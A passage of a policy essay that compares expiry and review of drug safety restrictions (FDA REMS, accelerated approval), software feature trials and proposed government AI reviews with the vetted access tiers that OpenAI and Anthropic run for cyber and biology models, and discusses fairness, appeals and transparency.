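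The test for the strictest programmes is harder to meet. The drug must be effective but so harmful that the FDA would refuse or withdraw approval without the restrictions. The restrictions must be proportionate to a specific risk named on the drug's label and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug, particularly for people who have life-threatening diseases or live far from a hospital. Within 30 days of imposing a restriction, the FDA must publicly explain how that restriction will reduce the risk.

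AI developers could easily copy the duty to state exactly what a restriction is for, which lets a reviewer check whether the reason still holds. If a developer cites only a model's "capabilities", a reviewer three years later has to guess which ones it meant.

For brand-name drugs, the company has to assess its programme within 18 months of approval, within three years, and in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more frequent assessments. For each of the programme's goals, an assessment must cover how far the company is meeting it, or whether the goal or the restrictions should change.

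The company may propose removing any part of the programme at any time if it gives an adequate rationale, and the FDA generally has 180 days to act on the proposal. The FDA can also order the company to propose a change, normally within 120 days, to ensure that the benefits outweigh the risks or to reduce the burden on the health system.

None of these dates ends a restriction. If the company files its three assessments and the FDA does nothing, patients and pharmacies have to keep following the programme. After three years, the FDA can cancel the remaining assessments if it finds that the company has identified the risks and is managing them adequately. The FDA can still keep the restrictions, which then have no review date.

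### What happened to the scheduled reviews

*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined how well this worked for the 199 programmes that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2011. By the end of 2011, 57 of those still in force had reached at least one assessment date, and the inspectors could obtain the FDA's reviews for 49.

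Of the 49 assessments that companies submitted, 23 lacked information that the FDA had asked for, and ten arrived late, by a median of 17 days. The FDA could not penalise a company for leaving out information requested only in the company's assessment plan. It could penalise lateness but had never done so. The agency also missed its own 60-day target in 28 of the 29 cases where it applied.

The inspectors did not judge the programmes themselves. They counted what the FDA's reviewers had concluded:

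| FDA's conclusion | All 49 programmes | The 19 strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Met all its goals | 7 | 1 |
| Did not meet all its goals | 21 | 8 |
| Could not tell | 17 | 8 |
| Gave no conclusion | 4 | 2 |

A programme could miss its goals without any patient coming to harm. The most common failing was that patients or prescribers didn't know enough about the drug's risks. Still, the FDA could not or did not say whether the restrictions worked when 21 of the 49 programmes reached a review date.

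Bad timing explains some of this. Three assessments came too early to support a conclusion, two of them after only six months. In other cases, the company's survey was too small or badly designed. When the FDA examined the restrictions on isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, it had no figures on how people had used the drug before the restrictions began. A developer trying to learn whether vetting prevents misuse will have the same problem if it starts measuring misuse only after it has restricted access to the model.

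Reviews that did find a fault often changed little. The inspectors looked at 11 programmes with faults in an earlier assessment, and 19 of the 22 faults were still there in the next one. The law also required the FDA to examine the strictest restrictions on at least one drug a year, but it had completed only one evaluation in four years. The law now requires them only "periodically".

By the end of 2011 the FDA had dropped 100 of the 199 programmes, but 92 of those consisted only of leaflets, which the FDA decided it could require without a REMS. It had ended just one of the 32 strictest programmes. Most of those 32 were less than four years old, so this doesn't prove that the FDA was neglecting them.

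A later study is more worrying because the programme it covers had been assessed for several years. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *JAMA*, examined the FDA's records on a group of fast-acting fentanyl products that are safe only for patients who already tolerate opioids. Analyses of insurance claims suggested that between a third and just over half of the patients who received them lacked that tolerance. The FDA had these results but had not substantially changed the programme by the time of the study. It tightened the rules in 2020.

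So a scheduled review can produce the right evidence and still have no effect, because it doesn't require anyone to decide. It is still better than a bare promise, because without the assessments the inspectors and the *JAMA* researchers would have had nothing to examine.

### How the clozapine and CAR-T restrictions ended

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people who have not been helped by other drugs. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that leaves the patient vulnerable to fatal infections. Until 2025, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a programme, and a pharmacy could not dispense the drug until someone had reported the patient's blood count.

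The FDA approved clozapine in 1989, and manufacturers kept registries of patients' blood tests from early on. In 2015 the FDA merged these registries into a single Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). From 24 February 2025 it no longer expected people to take part, according to ACCP's *Important Information Regarding FDA Release of Clozapine REMS* (2025). It formally ended the programme on 13 June 2025, some 35 years after approving the drug.

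The FDA (2025) reviewed the scientific literature and its own database of side effects, and ran studies with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own network of health records. Together these covered 20 years of data. The agency wanted to know whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and to what extent they monitored their patients' blood.

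The FDA concluded that a warning on clozapine's label was enough, because many more prescribers now seemed to understand the danger and medical training covered it. It had also heard from patients and caregivers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. Clozapine itself had not become safer. The risk was still highest in the first months of treatment and never fell to zero, and the FDA still tells doctors to test patients' blood.

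A good way to review a restriction is to ask what it adds to the other safeguards. The FDA already knew clozapine was dangerous, and it asked what the drug's safety programme still added to the care that doctors would give anyway. A developer reviewing a vetted tier could likewise ask how much harm the vetting prevents beyond what the model's classifiers and account monitoring already stop.

The substance of the FDA's answer applies less well to AI. Doctors want their patients to survive, so many will keep testing blood even if it isn't required. An attacker has no such reason to hold back once a developer removes a check. The clozapine decision is therefore a better precedent for lifting restrictions that protect users from a model's mistakes than for lifting those that guard against misuse.

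Ending the clozapine programme also took what Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) calls a "long and determined advocacy effort". In November 2024, outside advisers to the FDA voted 14 to 1 to end the programme.

The restrictions on CAR-T therapies ended sooner. These treatments use a patient's own immune cells, altered in a laboratory to attack the cancer. The treatment can cause *cytokine release syndrome*, an immune overreaction that can kill. According to *Eliminating REMS for CAR T-Cell Therapies*, only certified centres could give the treatment, and they had to train their staff and stock tocilizumab, a drug that treats the reaction. Patients had to stay within two hours of the centre for four weeks and avoid driving for eight. Rural patients often had to move temporarily.

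In June 2025 the FDA ended the REMS programme for approved CAR-T therapies because the programme was no longer needed to ensure that their benefits outweighed their risks (FDA, 2025). Eglovitch (2025) counted six products in *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*, the earliest approved in 2017, so the oldest restrictions had lasted about eight years. The label now carries the safety instructions, with shorter limits on travel and driving.

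Figures in OncLive's *FDA Removes REMS Programs* (2025) help explain why shorter limits made sense. Among about 430 patients who had the reaction after treatment in ordinary practice, half had it within four days and 97 percent by day 15. Only one of the 15 later cases was known to be severe. A four-week stay was a reasonable guess in 2017, when few people had received the treatment. By 2025, doctors had enough experience to see that the last two weeks protected very few patients.

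Here, too, the people inconvenienced by the restriction had organised. In June 2023 a society of transplant and cell therapy specialists brought together more than 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and others to consider whether the programme was still needed, according to ASTCT's *Advocacy Alert* (2025).

The routine assessments may well have supplied some of the evidence in both cases. But the FDA had no deadline for ending either programme, and both ended after doctors had pressed for it. If AI restrictions work the same way, those that inconvenience large security companies will get a serious review much sooner than those that affect a few virologists.

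### Release first, proof later

The restrictions described so far apply until someone shows that they are unnecessary. By contrast, the FDA's *accelerated approval* allows drugs for serious diseases onto the market before their benefit is confirmed. The agency can approve a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that it reasonably expects to predict a benefit. Doctors can then prescribe the drug while the company runs a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether patients live longer or better.

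*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), another *JAMA* study, examined how often these drugs were later shown to have a clinical benefit. It used public FDA records to identify 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. It then focused on the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all of which had more than five years to produce results.

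The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63 percent) to regular approval. Ten had been withdrawn for that use, and seven were still pending after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43 percent), so at least nine were converted without that kind of evidence.

Most of the gap comes from what the FDA accepts as confirmation. Across the whole period it converted 48 approvals, 19 of them on evidence of longer survival. Another 21 relied on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died, which doesn't always mean a longer life. Seven relied on how tumours responded, and one went ahead even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

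The researchers' standard is stricter than the FDA's, and a drug that hasn't yet been shown to extend life may still do so. Patients with no other treatment may reasonably prefer a likely benefit now to a certain one in six years. But the result shows a risk in setting deadlines for proof. If the decision-maker can accept weaker evidence than it first announced, a company can meet the deadline without supplying the promised proof.

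Missing the deadline did not end an approval either. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA has to set conditions for the trial, which can include a target completion date, and companies have to report progress about every six months. The law also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, but approval doesn't lapse on the target date, so the FDA still has to start the withdrawal itself.

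Anthropic's release of Fable 5 resembled accelerated approval in that UK AISI had not had time to finish its attempt at a universal jailbreak. Anthropic could have set a date for finishing that test and said which requests it would send back to the weaker model if the result was bad. This would have been practical because the model ran on Anthropic's own servers. Such a deadline is nearly useless for downloadable weights because nobody can recall them.

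### Expiry dates in Chrome and Kubernetes

Software projects have gone further by using automatic expiry. Google's Chrome browser does this with *origin trials*, which let websites try a new browser feature before it becomes standard.

The trials were a response to an earlier mistake. Browser makers used to offer experimental features under names with special prefixes, such as "-webkit-". Website developers built on these features as if they were finished, and the features became permanent without anyone deciding that they should. The makers couldn't remove or change them without breaking popular sites, and rival browsers had to imitate some of them.

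In an origin trial, a developer registers a website and receives a token, a piece of text to put in its pages. When Chrome finds a valid token, it switches the feature on for that site. The token expires on a set date, and the trial has its own end date. The team behind the feature can ask for an extension but is expected to show progress. Chrome normally switches the feature off if pages using it account for more than 0.5 percent of all page loads.

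An expiry date only works if people are willing to let a trial expire, and they become less willing as more of them depend on it. Google's cap keeps each trial small, so Google can still end it.

If thousands of companies build a preview model into their daily work, its developer will find it very hard to let the preview lapse, whatever the trial has revealed. AI developers have mostly ignored this problem. De Mooy (2026) pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that when US export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline for nineteen days in June, customers discovered without warning that a government could switch off a critical supplier. Capping the number of preview users would limit this dependence, but it would also weaken security by limiting how many defenders can use the model.

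Features of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, pass through alpha and beta test stages before general availability, and some stayed in beta for years. Beta features were normally switched on for everyone, so users came to rely on them and developers had little reason to finish them. Ingress, the interface that directs outside traffic to the right program, was in beta from 2015 until 2020.

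In *Moving Forward From Beta* (2020), the project announced a rule to keep new interfaces from staying in beta indefinitely. Once an interface reaches beta, its developers have three releases, about nine months at the time, to make it generally available or replace it with a new beta version. In both cases they mark the old beta as obsolete, and the project later removes it.

A team can still stay in beta indefinitely by issuing one new version after another. But each version takes work, and users have to move to it, so they will notice and probably complain. The rule should therefore make most teams prefer to finish testing.

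A fixed term that ends in a required decision seems a better model for a dangerous AI capability than a rule that opens access on a set date. If Anthropic had given Glasswing a nine-month term, at the end it would have had to open the capability, close the programme, or start a new term with a fresh public justification. A missed committee meeting would not have released an exploit-writing model, and Anthropic could not have continued the old arrangement without explaining why.

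### What AI developers have committed to

Anthropic set one date for Glasswing. When it announced the project on 7 April 2026, it promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and on the fixed flaws and improvements it could disclose. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a sceptical outside analysis, advised companies to treat that date as a checkpoint and not to pay extra for Mythos until someone had independently verified its abilities.

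Anthropic published an update on 22 May, day 45 of 90, with its counts of flaws found and patched. Read literally, this kept the promise. Anthropic does not seem to have published a fuller report around 6 July, when the 90 days ended.

Like the drug assessments due after six months, the May update came too early to answer the most important question. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, and promised much more detail about its partners' work once users had widely installed the patches. A July report would have shown whether they had come.

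Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws could have filled the gap. But Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the company did not update it between 22 May and around the start of September.

More fundamentally, Anthropic had promised only to report, so it could have published an excellent review on 6 July without reconsidering who could use Mythos. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a "Specialized Access" tier of its expanded verification programme. The tier also gives them new models as they become available. The announcement set no date for reviewing the tier or condition for ending it.

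Anthropic's risk reports are closer to scheduled review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the report published on 14 August, which covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic disclosed in it that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without bioweapon filters. It also gave itself a worse safety verdict than in February.

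This is good evidence that a recurring review can reveal bad news, even when a company reviews itself. It also shows that a fault can last for months between reviews, or survive one. The filters were off for eleven months ending by mid-August 2026, so they must have gone off by mid-September 2025, before the February verdict. A review helps only if somebody checks that the safeguards are running, which is a different job from arguing that they would work.

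OpenAI's written justifications for accepting a risk include the conditions under which the reasoning would fail. Those conditions could trigger a review as soon as one is needed, if someone is watching for them. A fixed review date is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the conditions have been met.

### Thirty days, and then?

The US government's voluntary review of new models is limited to 30 days. De Mooy, a technology policy consultant, objects that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out.

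Formally, the developer needs no permit to release the model on day 31. But officials had already had access to GPT-5.6 for about a month when the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch. A time limit has little effect if the government, as the stronger party, can make a new request on the day it ends.

De Mooy proposes a maximum period for every review, with release as the default when it expires. Officials who wanted to restrict a model for longer would have to invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds. Every review would end in one of five decisions:

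- The developer may proceed.
- It may proceed under conditions.
- It may release the model to a limited group.
- It must wait for a bounded period while someone gathers more evidence.
- It must restrict the model under an identified legal authority.

De Mooy would require officials to explain each decision in writing, citing published standards. Officials would tell a developer that disagreed how to get the restriction lifted, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. Officials would also publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. If they repeatedly failed to report, their power to review could lapse or return to Congress for renewal.

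The closed list is useful even without the default. In June, officials could limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies while denying that they had decided anything. Under De Mooy's rules, they would have had to call this a limited release and sign their reasons for it.

Release by default is harder to defend, because a deadline can pass without officials being satisfied that the system is safe. They may be short of staff, or the developer may not have sent what they needed. Incomplete submissions can be common. In the drug record, almost half of the companies' assessments were incomplete. If those restrictions had ended automatically, some companies would have gained by leaving out unfavorable information.

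The acceptable chance that a released model is unsafe depends on how much harm it could do. Suppose another month of restriction would cost users $100 million. If releasing an unsafe model would do $500 million of damage, release is the better choice only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 20 percent. If the damage would be $5 billion, the chance has to be below 2 percent. Without the tests, nobody can honestly put it that low for a model that writes exploits or designs viruses.

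De Mooy's own list contains part of the solution, since officials who lacked evidence could choose a bounded delay. But they would have to choose it before time runs out, and the proposal doesn't limit how often they could do so. Repeated delays could make the restriction effectively permanent.

It would be fairer if what happens after a missed deadline depended on who was late. Officials could have a few days to confirm that the developer's evidence is complete or object that it isn't. The review period would start once they confirmed, and pause while the developer owed them an answer. If officials then missed their deadline, the developer could release the model, but it would gain nothing by withholding test results and waiting.

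For the few capabilities that could cause irreversible harm, a restriction should stay in place even if officials miss the review deadline, because automatic expiry would favor the developer and leave the public to bear the risk of the officials' delay. A missed deadline should instead have a consequence such as an automatic report to Congress and a decision by a more senior official within two weeks. Users would still have to wait, but they would know who was responsible for the delay.

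## Restricted tiers that stay in place

A *permanent tier* is a restricted tier that its operator keeps running indefinitely as products enter and leave it. Prescription-only medicine is an example. Individual drugs leave it when people can safely buy them without seeing a doctor, but nobody expects the tier itself to close.

A restriction can last for three reasons. The operator may intend it to last, because it thinks some uses will always need vetting. The operator may have named a condition for ending the restriction that nobody has yet met. Or nobody may have checked whether the restriction still makes sense. An applicant fills in the same form in all three cases, so outsiders need other evidence to tell them apart:

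| Why the restriction lasts | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|
| By design | The operator says it will keep vetting, adds new products to the tier and keeps admitting people |
| Unmet criterion | The operator named a condition in advance, tests against it and reports how far short the product falls |
| Neglect | The operator has run no recent tests, its stated reason no longer holds, or applications go unanswered |

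An operator's actions before anyone asked about a restriction are better evidence than its later explanation, because an operator that forgot about the restriction can always claim to have kept it on purpose.

### OpenAI's levels for cybersecurity

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April, it added more levels and a model tuned for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

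By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed the difference with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, it wrote one but declined to run it against a live website. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack on a live target and tried it on a practice system. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less, so the levels differed more in which requests the model accepted than in its hacking ability.

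OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak. At the end of November, OpenAI described these levels:

- Users without approval get standard safeguards.
- *Daybreak Blue* reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Individuals and organisations can apply.
- *Daybreak Red* adds specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, for authorised penetration testing and exploit writing. Only organisations can apply.
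- GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red.

New models reach the Blue level last. In late November, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI at first reduced GPT-6 Astra's refusals only for Red customers, then extended this to Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval. These small steps widen access to a capability within a tier that stays closed to the public.

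OpenAI requires individual applicants to be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and the people who will do it. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and it warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*, that these checks won't prevent all misuse. It therefore keeps some safeguards on for approved users and forbids them to pass their access on to customers.

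People who switch off the required security settings can lose their approval. They then have to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

A refused applicant can do very little. In August, OpenAI stated that verification "does not support retries or appeals". By late November, it was letting some people try again, but its support staff still couldn't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

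OpenAI removed access from some Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user described losing an approval they had held for more than a month, reapplying as instructed and then failing the check. Support told them it couldn't restore the earlier result. This is one person's account, and the new check may have been right, but neither the user nor anyone else has a way to find out.

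In May, OpenAI expected access to broaden as it got better at verifying users, limiting them to approved work and monitoring misuse, but it gave no condition for ending the tier. It plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and tells customers to move to a newer cyber model. Keeping the tier while retiring the model suggests that OpenAI designed the tier to be permanent.

### Anthropic's three levels and the Glasswing members

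Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to offer a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three levels. The table lists the terms as of early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
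| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic still restricts access to its Mythos models, but the restriction keeps out far fewer people than it did in April, when the company offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work and may get an answer within two days.

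Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself. The launch partners it named were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

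Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access in October, and they didn't need new approval for current models. A new applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power station doesn't qualify an applicant by itself. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Some of the roughly 200 Glasswing members would probably fail that test today, since Anthropic admitted many of them to repair software rather than to attack power grids. Letting them stay avoids interrupting their work but gives them an advantage over identical organisations that applied later.

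Higher levels have stricter entry requirements. For Defense Access, an organisation needs multi-factor login and must replace its access keys at least weekly. From 15 December it will need phishing-resistant login. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates and a recent piece of client evidence.

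To monitor members, Anthropic keeps their data, for 30 days by default in the case of Mythos, and has people review automated safety flags. Some customers are exempt from data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove members that serve customers without approval. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

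Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. In the meantime, they keep any lower level they qualify for. This is fairer than OpenAI's rule in August, but the same company judges the second application. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave some general reasons for refusal. An organisation may do the wrong kind of work, be impossible to verify, operate where a government could compel access, or mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

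Like Specialized Access, the two lower levels get new models and have no stated condition for ending. As with OpenAI, the evidence suggests the tier is meant to be permanent, even though some capabilities once limited to it, such as searching source code for flaws, are now in general use.

### Biology: a preview ends but the vetting continues

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. In April 2026 OpenAI released it as a research preview for qualified business customers in the United States. Customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure environment. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced that the model was leaving preview on 11 September and was available globally, but only to eligible organisations in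 the trusted-access programme.

A product can therefore leave preview, finished and priced, without becoming available to the public. In this case, customer vetting remained in place after the test ended.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels. *Discovery* covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. *Research* covers frontier biology and includes the GPT-6 version, which OpenAI gives to a limited set of approved organisations. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research offers the stronger model. OpenAI has vetted the Research users more thoroughly, so the lighter monitoring makes sense if vetting and monitoring can partly replace each other.

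To apply, an organisation verifies its identity and explains its research. After approval, an owner or administrator accepts the terms. Laboratories at US universities can apply through their lead scientist. Approval covers internal work only. Anyone with a question about a decision can follow the instructions in the notice or contact support, but OpenAI describes no independent appeal. It also describes no condition for ending the tier. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another vetted tier, for organisations that want to use its general models for biology.

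Anthropic's equivalent is newer. *Made with Fable 5.1* said Anthropic had set up an access programme with the US government for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities and would soon open enrolment. In September, IntuitionLabs' consultancy report *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, as an invitation-only test. By the launch of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply. The launch announcement gave no entry requirements, grounds for refusal or target time for a decision, so virologists had much less information about how to get access than penetration testers did.

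### Two older tiers: cloned voices and face recognition

Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI previewed it in March 2024 with a few partners, who had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The company said the tests would help it decide whether and how to release the model widely. It also wanted society to prepare, for instance by having banks stop using voice to verify customers' identities.

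A year later, the model was still in limited preview. By early 2026 OpenAI was offering custom voices to a wider tier of developers, but they were still not in general use, because OpenAI limited them to customers it considered eligible and required those customers to upload a recording of the speaker giving consent.

The restriction on Voice Engine seems to remain partly because a criterion is unmet and partly through neglect. OpenAI named some conditions, but it can't make banks change their security, and it didn't say how many would have to. Other companies were already selling voice cloning to the public in 2023. Their products reduce what OpenAI's restriction can prevent, though they don't make cloning safe. A proper review would examine how much fraud the restriction still stops.

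Microsoft's restriction on face recognition is much more clearly deliberate. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that new customers would have to apply before using its cloud service to identify people by their faces, and it gave existing customers a year to get approval. It published the permitted uses. It left simpler functions, such as detecting that a photograph contains a face, open to everyone and withdrew others, including one for guessing people's emotions.

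The application rules, still in force in 2025, limited the service to customers and partners with a managed Microsoft account. This made it easier to check who they were but excluded many small businesses, regardless of how they intended to use the service. Microsoft also barred US police departments from using it, having promised in 2020 not to sell them face recognition until the country had a law governing the technology that was grounded in human rights. A single programme can therefore include both a lasting rule and a ban that depends on a condition outside the company's control.

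### How a medicine leaves the prescription tier

Since 1951, US law has required a prescription for drugs that people can't use safely without medical supervision. The FDA can lift the requirement for a drug when the public no longer needs that protection. A company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter usually has to show that ordinary shoppers can do what a doctor would otherwise do for them:

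- In a *label comprehension* study, people read the proposed packaging and answer questions about it.
- In a *self-selection* study, people decide whether the drug is right for them, and researchers check the decision against their medical history.
- In an *actual-use* study, people take the drug at home without supervision, and researchers check whether they follow the instructions.

The FDA approved the contraceptive pill Opill for over-the-counter sale in July 2023, 50 years after it first approved the drug for prescription use. In the actual-use study, almost 30 percent of participants reported taking more pills than they had received, so the researchers couldn't fully trust their records. The FDA's outside advisers still voted 17 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because the drug's dangers were small compared with those of an unwanted pregnancy.

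The FDA refused to let Merck sell the cholesterol drug Mevacor over the counter. In January 2005 its advisers voted 20 to 3 against the switch, and the agency turned Merck down again in 2008. The drug worked and was fairly safe, but too many shoppers couldn't tell whether they should take it, because that depended on their cholesterol level and other risks they couldn't feel.

In 2024 the FDA adopted a rule for drugs like this, for which a label alone isn't enough. A company can propose an extra condition for buying or using the drug without a prescription, such as a questionnaire in an app that turns away unsuitable customers. The company must show that the condition works and report any failure to apply it. The same ingredient can remain available by prescription for everyone else.

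Like the clozapine decision, these studies are a useful precedent mainly for AI tools that could harm their own users. Before opening a medical model to everyone, a developer could test whether people understand its limits, choose it for suitable problems, and act safely on its answers at home. A company that failed would know which study to improve, as Merck did, whereas OpenAI's support staff can't tell a refused applicant what went wrong.

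For misuse, a better precedent is pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy from which criminals make methamphetamine. Since 2006, US shops have had to keep it behind the counter, ask buyers for identification, record each sale and sell no more than 3.6 grams a day to one person. Buyers don't have to prove a medical need. A developer could offer some moderately dangerous capabilities on similar terms, with an identity check, a record and a cap on use. This wouldn't be safe for a capability that can do catastrophic harm with one answer, because a cap protects people only when the harm grows with use.

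### The argument for permanent tiers

The best reason for a permanent tier is that a penetration tester and an attacker can send identical requests, and even a better classifier can't tell them apart. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates on leading models. Vetting defenders can reduce those rates.

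Vetting also makes dangerous uses easier to trace. A criminal who joins under a real name leaves a record that the police can follow, which should deter some people even if the developer never reads their messages. Downloadable models leave the developer no record. But if someone uses an exploit three months after getting it from Mythos, Anthropic will already have deleted the conversation, which it stores for only 30 days unless it flags and keeps it. Customers exempt from data retention may leave no stored conversations. If a thief takes over an approved account, the record points to the wrong person, which is why both companies require secure logins.

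Calling a tier permanent can also be more honest than calling it temporary. If a developer thinks exploit writing will always need vetting, it should say so rather than promise general access "eventually", which would only postpone the argument. Saying so lets defenders plan for the restriction and critics object to it.

### Who gets left out

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Such lobbying is surely easier for a company with a lobbyist and an existing contract than for a two-person firm.

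Written requirements are fairer than lobbying, but they still cost small firms more per tester. Suppose the certificates, devices and staff time needed for a Red Team application cost $30,000. A firm with three testers pays $10,000 per tester, while a firm that fills all 75 places pays $400. Anthropic's separate route for small testing firms reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. A new firm still has to wait until its registration is a year old, and its competitors can win customers in the meantime.

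The developers also compete with some of the companies they vet. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which has used Mythos since August. In October, other companies could only register their interest in building a security product on Mythos. By December they could apply to build defensive products, provided that customers couldn't direct the model or see its raw output. That condition has a good safety reason, and Anthropic's own product was similarly restricted. But a company that controls a rival's access to a model can delay the rival without meaning to, by reviewing its own product first.

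OpenAI faces the same conflict, since it sells Daybreak's scanning and patching tools. In June it opened a partner programme that lets security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The programme helps the vendors OpenAI accepts, and makes its choice of vendors matter more to everyone else.

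Foreign defenders have the added problem of depending on the US government as well as the developer. The government takes part in Anthropic's Specialized Access reviews, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that excluding other countries could push them to use open-weight models or build their own. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but objects that developers set them without shared standards or a clear way for people who are denied access to challenge the decision.

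Restricted access extends to many countries, but they are mostly rich allies of the United States. Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries, and in June OpenAI reported partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. A hospital in a poorer country may run the same software with fewer people to repair it, so if access were based on need, it should be among the first to receive it.

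Four Comcast employees proposed public rules for early access in an essay for Aspen Digital. They argue that no developer knows enough about every industry's equipment to choose the right defenders, and that giving privileged access to one company but not its competitor distorts the market. They want a public framework that sets out who is eligible, what members must do, in what order they join, who coordinates the process and who defines the rules. Comcast would probably qualify, so it has an interest in the outcome, but smaller companies would also benefit from knowing the rules.

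Anthropic's current programme sets out in some detail who is eligible and what members must do. Anthropic makes the rules by default, since it can change them whenever it likes.

The available figures can't show how much unfairness there is. OpenAI's thousands of individuals and Glasswing's 200 organisations include only those admitted or due for admission, and neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants or refusals. Anthropic would have accepted most applicants if 250 organisations had asked to join Glasswing, but only 1 percent if 20,000 had asked.

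Both companies could publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals at each level, the typical wait, and a breakdown by country and size of organisation. They could add how many accounts they closed for misuse, which would help show whether the vetting works. None of this would identify an applicant or help an attacker much. Someone outside the team that made the original decision should hear appeals and be able to see the reasons withheld from the applicant. Appeals matter more in a permanent tier than in a pilot, because a mistake can keep a defender out for years instead of a few weeks.

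## Taking a released system back

A refused applicant never had access to lose. When a developer or a government decides that a release was a mistake, it takes something away from people who already use the system. It can do this in four ways:

- In a *rollback*, the developer replaces the current version with an earlier one.
- With *tightened safeguards*, the model stays in use but refuses more requests or passes them to a weaker model.
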